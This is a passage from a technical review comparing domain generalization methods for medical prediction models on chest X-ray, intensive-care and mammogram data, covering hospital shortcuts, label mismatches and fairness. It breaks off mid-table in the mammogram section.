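| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | Test | 99,934 | 4.90% |

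PadChest served as the test set because it is the only collection from outside the United States and earlier work had found it the hardest to transfer to. As with the fifth hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS, the result is for a difficult case rather than a typical one.

Every method trained the same network, a DenseNet-121 with ImageNet weights, on images with the same random flips, rotations and crops. Zhang and colleagues tried ten random settings per method, each with a new data split and new initial weights, and kept the best. They ran this search five times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the five best results. The standard deviation therefore includes variation from the search, which the ten-seed WILDS baselines leave out, as well as variation from the initial weights.

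They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. They chose all settings twice, once using held-back data from the two training hospitals and once using data from Bethesda. In one version of the task, the models predict eight labels at once, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and "no finding", and the score is the average of the eight AUROCs. In the other version, they predict only pneumonia. The table gives the scores on PadChest, with standard deviations in brackets.

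| Method | Eight labels, training-hospital selection | Eight labels, validation-hospital selection | Pneumonia, training-hospital selection | Pneumonia, validation-hospital selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.862 (0.007) | 0.845 (0.014) | 0.718 (0.053) | 0.697 (0.046) |
| Group DRO | 0.856 (0.004) | 0.860 (0.009) | 0.725 (0.048) | 0.730 (0.034) |
| IRM | 0.857 (0.019) | 0.846 (0.011) | 0.711 (0.076) | 0.693 (0.029) |
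| VREx | 0.846 (0.006) | 0.844 (0.012) | 0.719 (0.029) | 0.712 (0.034) |
| RVP | 0.847 (0.019) | 0.838 (0.015) | 0.727 (0.026) | 0.725 (0.051) |
| CORAL | 0.855 (0.010) | 0.850 (0.009) | 0.756 (0.007) | 0.735 (0.017) |
| MLDG | 0.803 (0.009) | 0.805 (0.023) | 0.600 (0.035) | 0.578 (0.039) |
| IGA | 0.794 (0.028) | 0.780 (0.015) | 0.639 (0.051) | 0.643 (0.055) |

With eight labels and training-hospital selection, ERM scores highest, and IRM, Group DRO and CORAL are within a point of it. MLDG and IGA are six or seven points behind, a gap much larger than the noise. MLDG's low score is surprising because it matched ERM on DomainBed's images and on pathology slides. Two training hospitals may be too few for MLDG, since each step can only learn from one and check the result on the other.

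On pneumonia, CORAL leads ERM by 3.8 points, but the difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the lead could be chance. The evidence that CORAL is more consistent is stronger. Its five results varied by less than a point, while ERM's varied by five, which would matter to a hospital that trains a single model. This advantage shrinks under validation-hospital selection, where CORAL's standard deviation rises to 1.7 points.

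The selection rule changes how the methods rank. With eight labels, choosing settings on Bethesda's data moves Group DRO from third place to first and ERM from first to fourth, 1.5 points behind Group DRO. But Group DRO's 0.860 is no better than the 0.862 that ERM reaches under the other rule. In both versions of the task, six of the eight methods scored lower when settings were chosen on Bethesda's data. A validation hospital helps if it resembles the test hospital more than the training hospitals do, and Bethesda apparently lacks the relevant similarities to Alicante.

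### What the two oracles add

The first oracle, which Zhang and colleagues trained with ERM on PadChest alone, scored 0.894 on the eight labels and 0.841 on pneumonia. ERM therefore loses about 3 points on the eight labels and 12 on pneumonia when the hospital changes, and none of the other methods closed much of that gap.

The oracle achieved this with far less data. PadChest has about 4,900 pneumonia images, while the two American training collections have about 23,000 between them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a hospital with enough labelled data of its own can train on that data, an option few benchmarks of the time had considered. In their experiments, doing so beat the domain generalization methods in almost every case. The resulting model would pick up the hospital's own spurious features, but that matters only if someone uses the model elsewhere.

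A second oracle, trained on all four collections, scored 0.900 on the eight labels but only 0.812 on pneumonia. Adding hundreds of thousands of American X-rays to the Spanish ones made the pneumonia model about 3 points worse in Spain. Scanner differences alone would be unlikely to cause this drop, which suggests that "pneumonia" does not mean quite the same thing in all four collections. If so, no penalty applied to the American data could recover the full 12 points.

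### Intensive care: a split with no measurable shift

The second benchmark uses the eICU Collaborative Research Database, which holds records from more than 200 American hospitals. A recurrent network uses a patient's first 48 hours of data, including heart rate, blood pressure, blood glucose and responsiveness, to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Zhang and colleagues excluded children, patients over 89 and those who died within the 48 hours, which left 30,680 patients, of whom 11.5% died.

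Each domain here is a region rather than a hospital. The training set has 18,007 patients from 123 hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast. The validation set comes from another 25 hospitals with no recorded region, and the test set has 10,827 patients from 52 hospitals in the South. Zhang and colleagues chose the South for testing because its patients looked the most distinctive. About 21% of them are African American, compared with 2% to 8% in the training regions.

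ERM scored 0.879 in the South under training-region selection. The oracle trained only on southern patients scored 0.852, and the one trained on all regions scored 0.878. Adding southern patients to the training data therefore made no difference, though it should have helped if they differed from other patients in ways that affect the prediction. The southern oracle probably scored lower because it had fewer patients to learn from. As Zhang and colleagues say, the South is likely not out of distribution, so this split cannot show whether a method helps with unfamiliar hospitals.

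It can still show how much a method lowers performance when there is no problem for it to fix. All seven alternatives scored below ERM, from 0.876 for MLDG down to 0.856 for Group DRO, although most of these differences are within the noise. Zhang and colleagues then took the methods with an adjustable penalty and gradually raised its weight, from a level where the method is equivalent to ERM to one where it strongly enforces invariance. Performance in the South was best at the settings closest to ERM, and strong penalties lowered it significantly. A penalty can only remove information that differs between regions, and here that information was evidently useful in all of them.

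Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, found significant differences between eICU regions in demographics, vital signs and laboratory results, so the absence of a gap doesn't mean that the regions are alike. They trained logistic regression models to predict death, first on single hospitals and then on whole regions, and compared each model's AUROC elsewhere with its AUROC in the hospital or region where it was trained. Between single hospitals the median change was −0.018, and AUROC fell by more than 0.065 in a quarter of transfers. Between regions the median change was −0.001. The smaller drop between regions may come partly from larger samples (5,000 stays per region and 1,631 per hospital), but pooling many hospitals also averages out local practices.

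*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* offers a similar explanation. With so many hospitals in the database, nearly every hospital in the test region has a close match in the training regions. It also cites a follow-up study in which researchers struggled to find any part of eICU where models fail. Before these benchmarks, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) had reported in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* that one model trained across eICU's centres transfers well to distinct hospitals, even compared with a model retrained on a hospital's own data.

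Averages can also hide harm to some patients. Singh and colleagues compared the share of deaths that a model misses among African American, Hispanic and Asian patients with the share it misses among everyone else. When models moved between regions, the two shares typically differed by 4 percentage points, although overall AUROC barely changed.

### Planting a misleading clue

The eICU regions held no harmful shift, so Zhang and colleagues created shifts artificially. In the first experiment they gave the model an extra input, a copy of the answer (died or survived) that is wrong for some patients. In the most extreme version, the copy is wrong for none of the patients in one training region, 10% in the second and 20% in the third. It is wrong for half the patients in the validation region, where it therefore carries no information, and for 90% in the South. As in Colored MNIST, an input that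 predicts the answer in training usually points to the opposite answer in the South. In milder versions, the copy is wrong for an average of 30% or 50% of training patients.

The second experiment distorts an existing input, the patient's weight on admission, by adding random noise whose average depends on the outcome. In the training regions the noise tends to raise the recorded weight of patients who die and lower that of survivors. The validation region has no such link, and in the South it runs the other way. Zhang and colleagues varied both the average strength of the link and how much it differs between training regions. (They give the two sizes of this difference as 0.5 and 1.0 in their results but 0.1 and 0.5 in their description.)

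Similar patterns can arise in practice. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* points out that one hospital's sepsis protocol may prescribe a particular set of tests whenever staff suspect infection, and a model can then learn to look for the tests instead of the illness. The next table shows AUROC in the South. "Best alternative" means whichever of the seven other methods did best in each setting, which favors the alternatives because a developer would not know in advance which one to pick.

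| Planted clue | ERM, training-region selection | Best alternative | ERM, validation-region selection | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied answer, 10% wrong | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| Copied answer, 30% wrong | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| Copied answer, 50% wrong | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |
| Noise, strength 1, regions similar | 0.388 | 0.440 (CORAL) | 0.446 | 0.596 (IGA) |
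| Noise, strength 1, regions varied | 0.556 | 0.655 (RVP) | 0.561 | 0.669 (RVP) |
| Noise, strength 2, regions similar | 0.209 | 0.234 (CORAL) | 0.492 | 0.513 (IGA) |
| Noise, strength 2, regions varied | 0.244 | 0.281 (MLDG) | 0.506 | 0.546 (IGA) |
| No planted clue | 0.879 | 0.876 (MLDG) | 0.871 | 0.869 (MLDG) |

When the copied answer is nearly always right in training, ERM relies on it and ranks southern patients worse than chance. RVP and IGA score 9 or 10 points higher than ERM there, well outside the noise, but 0.400 is still worse than chance, and ERM trained on the original records scores 0.879. When the copied answer is worthless on average, the methods have nothing to correct and all score about the same. RVP also scores 10 points higher than ERM in one of the noise experiments.

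How the settings were chosen mattered more than the training method. Choosing them in the validation region, where the copied answer is useless, instead of in the training regions raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678. That gain was four times the largest gain from switching methods while still choosing settings in the training regions. Zhang and colleagues had designed the validation region to fall between the training regions and the South. A real developer would need luck to find a hospital like that, and the X-ray experiment, which used a real validation hospital, showed no such benefit.

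Greater variety among the training regions also helped. With noise of strength 1, it raised ERM's score from 0.388 to 0.556 under training-region selection, more than any change of method did in the same setting. This fits the reasoning behind IRM and VREx, though ERM benefited too.

Strong performance on artificial tests may not carry over to real data. Under validation-region selection, IGA has the best score in four of the seven planted settings, although some of its leads are within the noise, but it was one of the two worst methods on real X-rays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real spurious features are subtler and more numerous than a single planted one. They also advise against judging a method by its performance on Colored MNIST, where their own results matched DomainBed's.

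### When sex predicts death in the training data

In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the records unchanged but removed patients so that death rates differed by sex. In the Midwest, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women had died. The figures were 70% and 10% in the West, and 60% and 15% in the Northeast. In the South they reversed the pattern, so that 10% of men and 50% of women had died. A model can lower its training loss by inferring a patient's sex and predicting death for men, but this will lead to wrong predictions in the South.

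They ran the experiment first without sex as an input and then with it. Under training-region selection, ERM scored 0.766 without it and 0.652 with it. The best alternatives scored 0.782 and 0.657, and an oracle trained on all regions scored 0.849 and 0.826. A milder version with pneumonia X-rays gave similar results. With sex withheld, ERM scored 0.640 and CORAL, the best alternative under the same selection rule, scored 0.653.

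Zhang and colleagues also used this design to test fairness, by comparing the share of deaths that a model correctly predicts among men with the share among women. In the South, ERM's share was 25 percentage points higher for men when the model wasn't given patients' sex, and 53 points higher when it was. A model that ignored sex should be both fairer and more accurate here, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method improved on both counts, because the fairer models generally had a lower AUROC.

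Their results include a possible exception. With sex included and settings chosen in the validation region, VREx had a gap of 40 points and an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 53 points and 0.689 for ERM. RVP also did better than ERM on both measures. The gaps varied so much over five repeats that neither result is clear evidence of an improvement, though an improvement is still possible.

### Fairness at a new hospital

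Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful result on real X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic labels, six training methods and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together), and tested them on five other X-ray collections. Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi worked on both this study and the earlier one.

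The models' features encoded a lot of demographic information. Yang and colleagues froze each trained network and tested how well a simple classifier could predict a patient's age, race or sex from the network's features. Networks whose features allowed better predictions tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. For example, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap at the original hospital with little loss of AUROC.

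A model's AUROC in Boston was a good guide to its AUROC at other hospitals, but its fairness in Boston was not a good guide to its fairness elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of label and patient group, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other hospitals. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics gave smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model that was fairest in Boston. Of the six training methods, DANN, which removes this information during training, gave the smallest gaps on average.

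The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. In the 2021 experiment, the methods tried to remove differences between regions, and training did not use patients' sex. In the 2024 study, Group DRO and DANN used patients' age, race and sex directly. Both studies found that models with more access to demographic information treated groups less equally. For example, adding sex to the inputs doubled the gap in predicted deaths.

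Yang and colleagues report extremely small p-values for their recommendations, such as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ERM. The comparison covers 42 combinations of collection, label and patient group, and a rank test on two sets of 42 numbers cannot give a p-value that small. The tests presumably compared the 1,000 resampled averages they also describe, and researchers can choose how many of those to generate. The 42 combinations also share the same five test collections. The direction of the result is credible, but it is much less certain than the p-values imply. For the "no finding" label, models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities were more trustworthy for some groups than for others.

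### Four intensive-care databases instead of four regions

*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* repeated the intensive-care comparison on data that do contain a shift. It uses 311,400 stays from four databases: AUMCdb from Amsterdam, HiRID from Switzerland, MIMIC-IV from Boston, and all of eICU as a single domain. Each database is the test set once, with the other three used for training. The models predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. For kidney injury, a model trained on HiRID scores an AUROC of 0.826 on HiRID, whereas ERM trained on the other three databases scores 0.683 there.

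Averaging the published scores over the four test databases gives the following.

| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| Group DRO | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.740 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.777 | 0.744 |
| MLDG | 0.821 | 0.773 | 0.737 |
| VREx | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| Fishr | 0.744 | 0.690 | 0.590 |

Fishr penalizes differences between hospitals in how much the gradients vary from patient to patient. Group DRO did significantly better than ERM in two of twelve comparisons and significantly worse in none, but on average the two are level. Testing on a single held-out hospital can mislead. For example, VREx raised the score on kidney injury in the Swiss data from 0.683 to 0.754, half of the way to the Swiss model's own score, but lowered it on the same task in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656.

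Training on several databases helped more reliably. Models trained on three of them usually did about as well on the fourth as the best model trained on any single one, so a developer doesn't have to guess which hospital most resembles the new one. However, the predicted risks were often too high, which AUROC doesn't detect, so the models would need recalibrating on local patients.

### Two later methods that report gains

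Since then, two groups have reported improvements from methods based on a similar idea: a model's errors should not lean in a particular direction at any one hospital. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine databases with 400,000 patients from three continents. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta$, they minimize

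$$\sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i - x_i\beta)^2 + (\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big]$$

where $\bar r_e$ is the average of the errors $y_i - x_i\beta$ in database $e$, counting overestimates and underestimates with opposite signs. With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. Larger values push the average error in each database towards zero. Unlike VREx, the penalty does not ask for equally large errors everywhere, so a hospital with noisier data need not drag down the rest. Londschien and colleagues also built a version for boosted decision trees, which medical researchers often use for such records.

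Londschien and colleagues trained on six general databases, leaving one out at a time, and kept three unusual ones only for testing. In predicting a patient's creatinine level, a sign of kidney function, the penalty on the tree models lowered the squared error by about 1% for four of the test databases and by 3% for the most unusual one, from a Chinese children's hospital. The researchers also expressed these small gains as numbers of patients. For several databases, a hospital would need about twice as many patients of its own to match the penalized model as to match the unpenalized one.

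This partly contradicts the earlier null results, but the size of the gain depends on $\gamma$. Holding out each training database in turn usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the three unusual databases. A developer could therefore identify the settings with the largest gains only in hindsight, as with IRM on Colored MNIST. The measure of success also differs. Correcting a model that predicts too high for every new patient lowers its squared error without changing how it ranks them, so AUROC would stay the same. Ranking did improve in some cases, such as at the children's hospital, where a measure of how well the models pick out patients with acute kidney injury rose by about 4%.

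An earlier, much smaller experiment supports the opposite conclusion. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) trained models on data from four eICU regions to predict heart rate and tested them on MIMIC-III, an older Boston database. DRIG, the method the paper proposed, improved on least squares, but anchor regression and Group DRO did not. The experiment used only 784 training patients and 67 test patients, so this is weak evidence.

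For X-rays, *CIV-DG* (Bai, Su and Nie, 2026) held out CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the successor to Chest-Xray8 in turn. Its method penalizes errors that depend on the hospital among patients of the same sex and similar age, because hospitals attract different patients. The method's average AUROC was 84.2%, compared with 80.1% for ERM, 82.9% for LISA and 82.6% for SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training. Standard deviations over five runs were 0.2 to 0.4 points, so these leads are much clearer than any in the 2021 comparison.

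But Bai and colleagues' control experiment weakens the explanation. A version labelled "Random Z", where Z stands for the hospital, still reached 82.5%. If its hospital labels were random, about 60% of the gain over ERM did not come from knowing where a patient was treated. The method also assumes that the hospital does not directly affect the recorded diagnosis, which is doubtful when each collection has its own labelling procedure. Bai and colleagues also ran the comparison baselines themselves, on top of a frozen medical image network, and did not describe how thoroughly they tuned ERM.

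The larger comparison by researchers with no method of their own to promote thus agrees with the 2021 findings, while the studies that propose a method report gains of a few per cent. Local data still help more than these methods do. Londschien and colleagues found that a hospital with very few patients should use the outside model unchanged, one with more should adjust that model to its patients, and one with very many should ignore outside data. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match a model trained on the six large databases. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compares a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV, likewise concludes that outside data help only when local data are scarce. It also reports that simple models such as logistic regression worked more reliably across the two hospitals than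 boosted trees and neural networks, which often overfitted to local patterns.

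## Adding hospitals and checking labels: chest X-rays and mammograms

In the eight-method comparison, none of the alternatives reliably beat ERM on real X-rays. Developers can also change the data by adding hospitals or checking that labels mean the same thing at each hospital. Adding hospitals usually helps. On five unseen X-ray collections, a model trained on five sources had an average AUROC about four points higher than a typical model trained on one. But adding a second hospital can make a model worse if the disease is much more common at one of the two. And if a new hospital uses a diagnostic term differently, no training method can detect this from the other hospitals' data.

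### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which were used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also broader, because the software that read its reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

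The table shows AUROC for a DenseNet-121 trained on data from one or both of the larger hospitals.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of five comparisons, a model did significantly worse on outside X-rays than on new ones from its training hospitals. Both exceptions involve Indiana, which had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Training on NIH data instead of Mount Sinai's own lowered the score at Mount Sinai by 11 points, and the reverse swap lowered the score at NIH by 3.

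The highest score, 0.931 on the pooled test set, is misleading. The same model scores only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately, about the same as the single-hospital models. It scores higher on the pooled set because it can rank Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in that set come from Mount Sinai, but only about a fifth of the other X-rays do. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, scores 0.861.

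Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but it didn't need them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards without error. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different makers and had different rates of pneumonia, so a model can learn the same kind of shortcut within one hospital.

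To test the effect of the difference in prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, pooled test set | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
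| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the differences between hospitals grow, the model scores higher on pooled data and lower in Indiana. Training-domain validation would therefore favour models that use the shortcut. The rise on pooled data is much larger than noise would explain. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because it depends on those 39 cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

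In the first table, the model trained on both hospitals scored best in Indiana, even though pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. Its lead could be due to chance, but a model may well learn the shortcut and still benefit from the additional X-rays.

### When the same word means different things

Mount Sinai's liberal labels are an example of a wider problem. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that differences in labels harm generalization between X-ray collections more than differences in images do. They began with odd results from a model trained on NIH data and tested on PadChest, the Spanish collection.

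| Finding | AUROC at NIH | AUROC on PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The model lost 13 points on infiltration but gained 9 or 10 on consolidation and pneumonia. An unfamiliar scanner does not easily explain this, because it affects every image and should make most findings harder to detect. All three findings can appear as pale, dense areas in the lung, so it is hard to see why a Spanish scanner would obscure one and clarify the others. "Infiltration" is also a notoriously vague term. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, left it out of their comparison of four collections because it was too ambiguous to match with a label elsewhere.

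Cohen and colleagues found poor agreement between the original NIH labels and those of groups that had relabelled some of the same images. They suggest this is because labelling software misreads reports, radiologists disagree with one another, and local custom influences what a report mentions. Rafferty and Rajan show a report from MIMIC-CXR for a patient sent "to evaluate for pneumonia". The radiologist found no sign of it, but the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia.

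The uneven pattern of gains and losses doesn't prove the argument, because a change in the images can also affect findings unequally. A slight blur, for example, could hide a small nodule but leave a large mass visible. A score can also rise because the new hospital has more obvious cases or more careful labels, and people checked 27% of PadChest's labels by hand. Every entry in the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) also did better on external X-rays from NIH than on the internal PadChest test, and the organisers caution that the two sets differed in both labels and images.

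Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, because they kept the X-rays fixed and changed only the source of the labels. Two consultant radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays. For consolidation, they agreed closely about what the reports said (a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance), but labels from the reports agreed poorly with labels from the images (about 0.22). The two sets of labels agreed better for fluid around the lungs (about 0.55). Someone who sees only the image has to guess whether a dense area is an infection, while a radiologist writing a report can also use the patient's history.

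The choice of label also affected the models' scores. For consolidation, the average AUROC was 0.77 with labels from images and 0.71 with labels from reports. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the choice of label changed which models scored best. Among models pretrained on images with text and then fine-tuned, the rankings under the two kinds of label had a correlation of only about 0.2. A benchmark's ranking of methods can therefore depend on the source of the labels, even within one hospital.

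Invariance penalties can't correct for a new hospital defining a label differently. Suppose that of 1,000 X-rays, 200 show dense patches, 100 show a faint haze and 700 show neither. Every training hospital calls both patterns infiltration, while the new hospital uses the word only for haze. A model that has learned the training definition perfectly scores an AUROC of 1 at the training hospitals. At the new one, with the same mix of images, it scores 0.89 if it is equally confident about both patterns, and 0.78 if it is more confident about dense patches. IRM and VREx have nothing to penalize because the training hospitals all use the same definition, and CORAL's penalty doesn't use labels.

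If the training hospitals define the label differently, IRM and VREx can detect the conflict, but they can only discourage the model from using the disputed features, which may be essential to the new hospital's definition. That definition depends on the hospital's staff and software, so a developer has to ask them or obtain some of their labelled X-rays.

Developers can at least avoid merging labels that don't match. *Foundation Ark* (2023) trains one network on several collections but gives each its own output layer, so the pneumonia label can differ between collections. Cohen and colleagues suggest presenting a prediction as "NIH pneumonia" instead of "pneumonia". They also gave each collection its own classifier weights for every finding and added a penalty that pulled the weights for the same finding together. The weights merged more easily for some findings than for others, which may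 indicate where definitions differ. With either approach, a new hospital still has to work out which version of a label to use.

Cohen and colleagues are also wary of training on local data. In their experiments, local training worked better than training on larger outside collections, but they suspect the model was partly learning local labelling habits. The same doubt applies to the Spanish oracle's 12-point lead on pneumonia in the eight-method comparison.

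### Five sources against one

Yao, Prosky and colleagues (2019), in *A Strong Baseline for Domain Adaptation and Generalization in Medical Imaging*, tested how much it helps to train on a variety of hospitals. They trained a DenseNet-121 to classify X-rays as normal or abnormal, using each of five collections alone and then all five together. They tested it on five other collections, from Indiana, Canada and three sources in China. The last column gives the average AUROC across the unseen collections.

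| Training source | Training X-rays | Indiana | Canada | China 1 | China 2 | China 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 200,874 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.737 |
| CheXpert | 152,938 | 0.744 | 0.789 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.694 | 0.739 |
| NIH | 89,322 | 0.758 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.771 | 0.736 | 0.757 |
| PadChest | 88,207 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.774 |
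| Australia | 100,000 | 0.791 | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| All five | 631,341 | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.772 | 0.797 |

In Yao and colleagues' results, the model trained on all five sources leads clearly on two unseen Chinese collections, ties on the third, and is a fraction of a point behind the best single-source model in Indiana and Canada. They slightly overstate this when they write that it did best on every unseen collection. On average, the combined model beats the Australian model by 1.4 points and the typical single-source model by about 4. The 4-point gap is more relevant because a developer with no data from the new hospital can't know to pick the Australian collection.

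The combined model also had several times as much data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity. The single-source results suggest that quantity matters less, since the model trained on MIMIC-CXR, the largest source, had the lowest average. The task also helped, because sorting X-rays into normal and abnormal avoids most disputes over terms like infiltration. The benefit of combining sources may be smaller for specific diagnoses.

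Rafferty and Rajan report much larger drops in performance between collections. Their DenseNet trained on MIMIC-CXR had an average AUROC over six labels of 0.879 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.501, no better than guessing, on CheXpert. Different label definitions are unlikely to be the cause, because the same software labelled both collections. Yao and colleagues scored 0.851 on a simpler task with the same training and test collections. Rafferty and Rajan's scores also vary between networks, from 0.54 to 0.88 for models trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, with one run each. Something in the image preparation or training probably caused the drop, so these figures are a poor guide to how much performance falls when the hospital changes.

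### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found many cases in which adding training data from a second hospital did harm. They trained a DenseNet-121 on one of four X-ray collections, then added a second collection and trained it again. Twelve ordered pairs of collections and nine labels gave 108 comparisons. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals, and reported the lowest of the four figures, the worst-group accuracy. Adding the second hospital lowered it in 47 comparisons, or 43%, even though half the groups came from the added hospital. When they kept the total number of X-rays the same, the share rose to 51%.

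They blame the shortcut that Zech and colleagues had described. If a disease is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B, a network that recognises the hospital can lower its training loss by leaning towards "disease" at A and "healthy" at B. This raises accuracy for A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, and lowers it for A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. Accuracy moved in this way in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the networks' features, even for hospitals absent from the networks' training data. A network trained to identify the hospital from the central 8 by 8 pixels of the image could pick the right one out of four 73% of the time.

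The harm depends on which hospital a developer adds. The next table gives the share of comparisons in which adding each collection lowered worst-group accuracy, first with the original data and then after Compton and colleagues equalized disease prevalence between the two hospitals by removing X-rays, mostly of patients without the disease.

| Added collection | Harmful as it stands | Harmful after balancing |
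|---|---|---|
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 33% | 11% |

Adding a hospital where the disease is rarer tends to do more harm, and NIH has low rates of most of these diseases. The difficulty of the diagnosis may matter too. Extra data nearly always helped with an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see, but often hurt with pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to see, so a network is more likely to rely on clues to which hospital the image came from.

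Balancing is a simple but imperfect remedy. It improved on the unbalanced pair in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had hurt performance, but the balanced pair beat the single hospital in only 33 of those. Where the second hospital had already helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discards data.

These results are compatible with the gains from training on five sources, because the two studies measured different things. Yao and colleagues measured AUROC at unseen hospitals, while Compton and colleagues measured performance on the worst group at hospitals that had supplied training data. Average performance can improve while performance on one group gets worse. Part of the loss may come from the cut-off between "disease" and "healthy". Adding a hospital with little pneumonia lowers the probability that a model assigns to pneumonia, so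 it misses more cases at a fixed cut-off even if it ranks patients as well as before. A developer could correct that without removing any data. Compton and colleagues also used an average score to decide when to stop training, and they acknowledge that using the worst group's score might have given better results.

Adding hospitals also has mixed effects with intensive-care records. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted death at 12 hospitals from the eICU database, with 1,500 training patients each. Adding one hospital's data to another's raised AUROC by 0.08 in one case and lowered it by 0.01 in another. To decide which hospitals to add, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart and used its confidence as a measure of how much the hospitals differ. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUROC from 0.842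 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

The measure only roughly predicts how AUROC changes from one hospital to another. Its correlation with that change was only −0.30, though differences in patients' age, sex and race predicted it no better. The measure also requires patient records from the hospital where the model will run, so it can't be used for a hospital that has supplied no data. It doesn't require data on which patients died, so it is practical for a hospital that has records but few labels.

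### Mammograms from Egypt and Sweden

In *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*, Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025) compared data and algorithms more directly. They trained models to detect cancer on five public mammogram collections: two from the United States (CBIS-DDSM and EMBED), two from Portugal and one from Cyprus. They used two other collections, one each from Egypt and Sweden, only for testing. They trained each network first to recognise lesions in small patches, then on whole mammograms.

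They ran ERM, IRM and VREx on two networks, ResNet34 and the newer ConvNeXt-tiny. They also ran IRM with its penalty set to zero, a baseline that studies of invariance methods often use instead of ERM. The table gives AUROC.

| Network | Method | CBIS-DDSM (ID) | EMBED (ID) | Egypt (OOD) | Sweden (OOD) |
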